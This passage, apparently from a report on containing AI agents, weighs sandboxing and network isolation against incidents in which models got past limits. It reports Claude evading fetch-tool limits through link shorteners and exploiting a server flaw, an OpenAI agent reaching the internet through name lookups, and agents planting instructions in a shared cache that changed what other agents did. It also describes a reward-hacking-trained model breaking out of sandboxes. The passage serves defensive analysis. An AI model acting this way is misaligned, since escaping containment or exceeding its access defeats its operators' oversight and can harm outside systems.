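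Anthropic now recommends that outside testers give sandboxes no internet access by default. The sandbox should connect only to the model, and the model's access keys should be stored outside the sandbox. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of describing the environment. If the operator is wrong about the connection, an instruction still applies, but a false description may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated.

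In October, Anthropic went further and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around restrictions on data, and exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic cut off access even though it judged the effects minimal and the behavior much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

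A ban on all outside connections except the one to the model is easier to check than a list of permitted sites, because any other outside connection is a failure. But an evaluation without live websites can't fully measure how a model behaves on them, and the ban does not cover the products in which customers let Claude use the web.

### Whether sandboxing is enough

Green (2026) discusses the wider dispute in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, describes his role as mostly refereeing other people's arguments.

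Some of the problems he describes were ordinary mistakes. He notes that OpenAI missed the warnings and rebuilt Artifactory without fixing a Linux flaw that had been public for weeks. A better-run sandbox would have given the agents fewer opportunities.

Other evidence suggests that fixing such mistakes will not be enough. In late September, a month after publishing its plan, OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model after an agent used name lookups to reach a chatbot on the internet. The case partly supports both sides, since the boundary failed again but OpenAI caught the agent and stopped the training.

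Green also warns of worms that spread between agents, a danger that isolating sandboxes from each other does not remove. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green notes that OpenAI's agents left instructions in a shared package cache, and that the instructions changed what other agents did. A worm needs a message that takes over an agent and an agent that passes the message on, and Green argues that personal agents connected to email, Slack and shared documents would also provide both. OpenAI researchers have shown that models will spread self-copying instructions of this kind, but Green knows of no case outside tests.

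Separate storage closes this channel between coding sandboxes, but it does not work for a personal agent, because the agent has to read and send messages to do its job.

The strength of the sandbox itself is also disputed. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the security company Trail of Bits, which found that an ordinary virtual machine could not contain GPT-5.6-Cyber. Even harmless-looking features, such as a display, gave the model more to attack. This is a reason to remove unnecessary features and put network controls outside the virtual machine, where they can still work after it fails.

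CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, argues that a sandbox determines which services an agent can reach but not what it may do there. In its example, an agent could use a booking service and act on anyone's reservation. OpenAI's shared Artifactory credential had a similar weakness because it allowed writing as well as reading.

Better training reduces the number of agents that test the boundary. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. Training can change the rate in the calculation above, but an operator with 20,000 runs would need an extremely low rate to rely on training alone.
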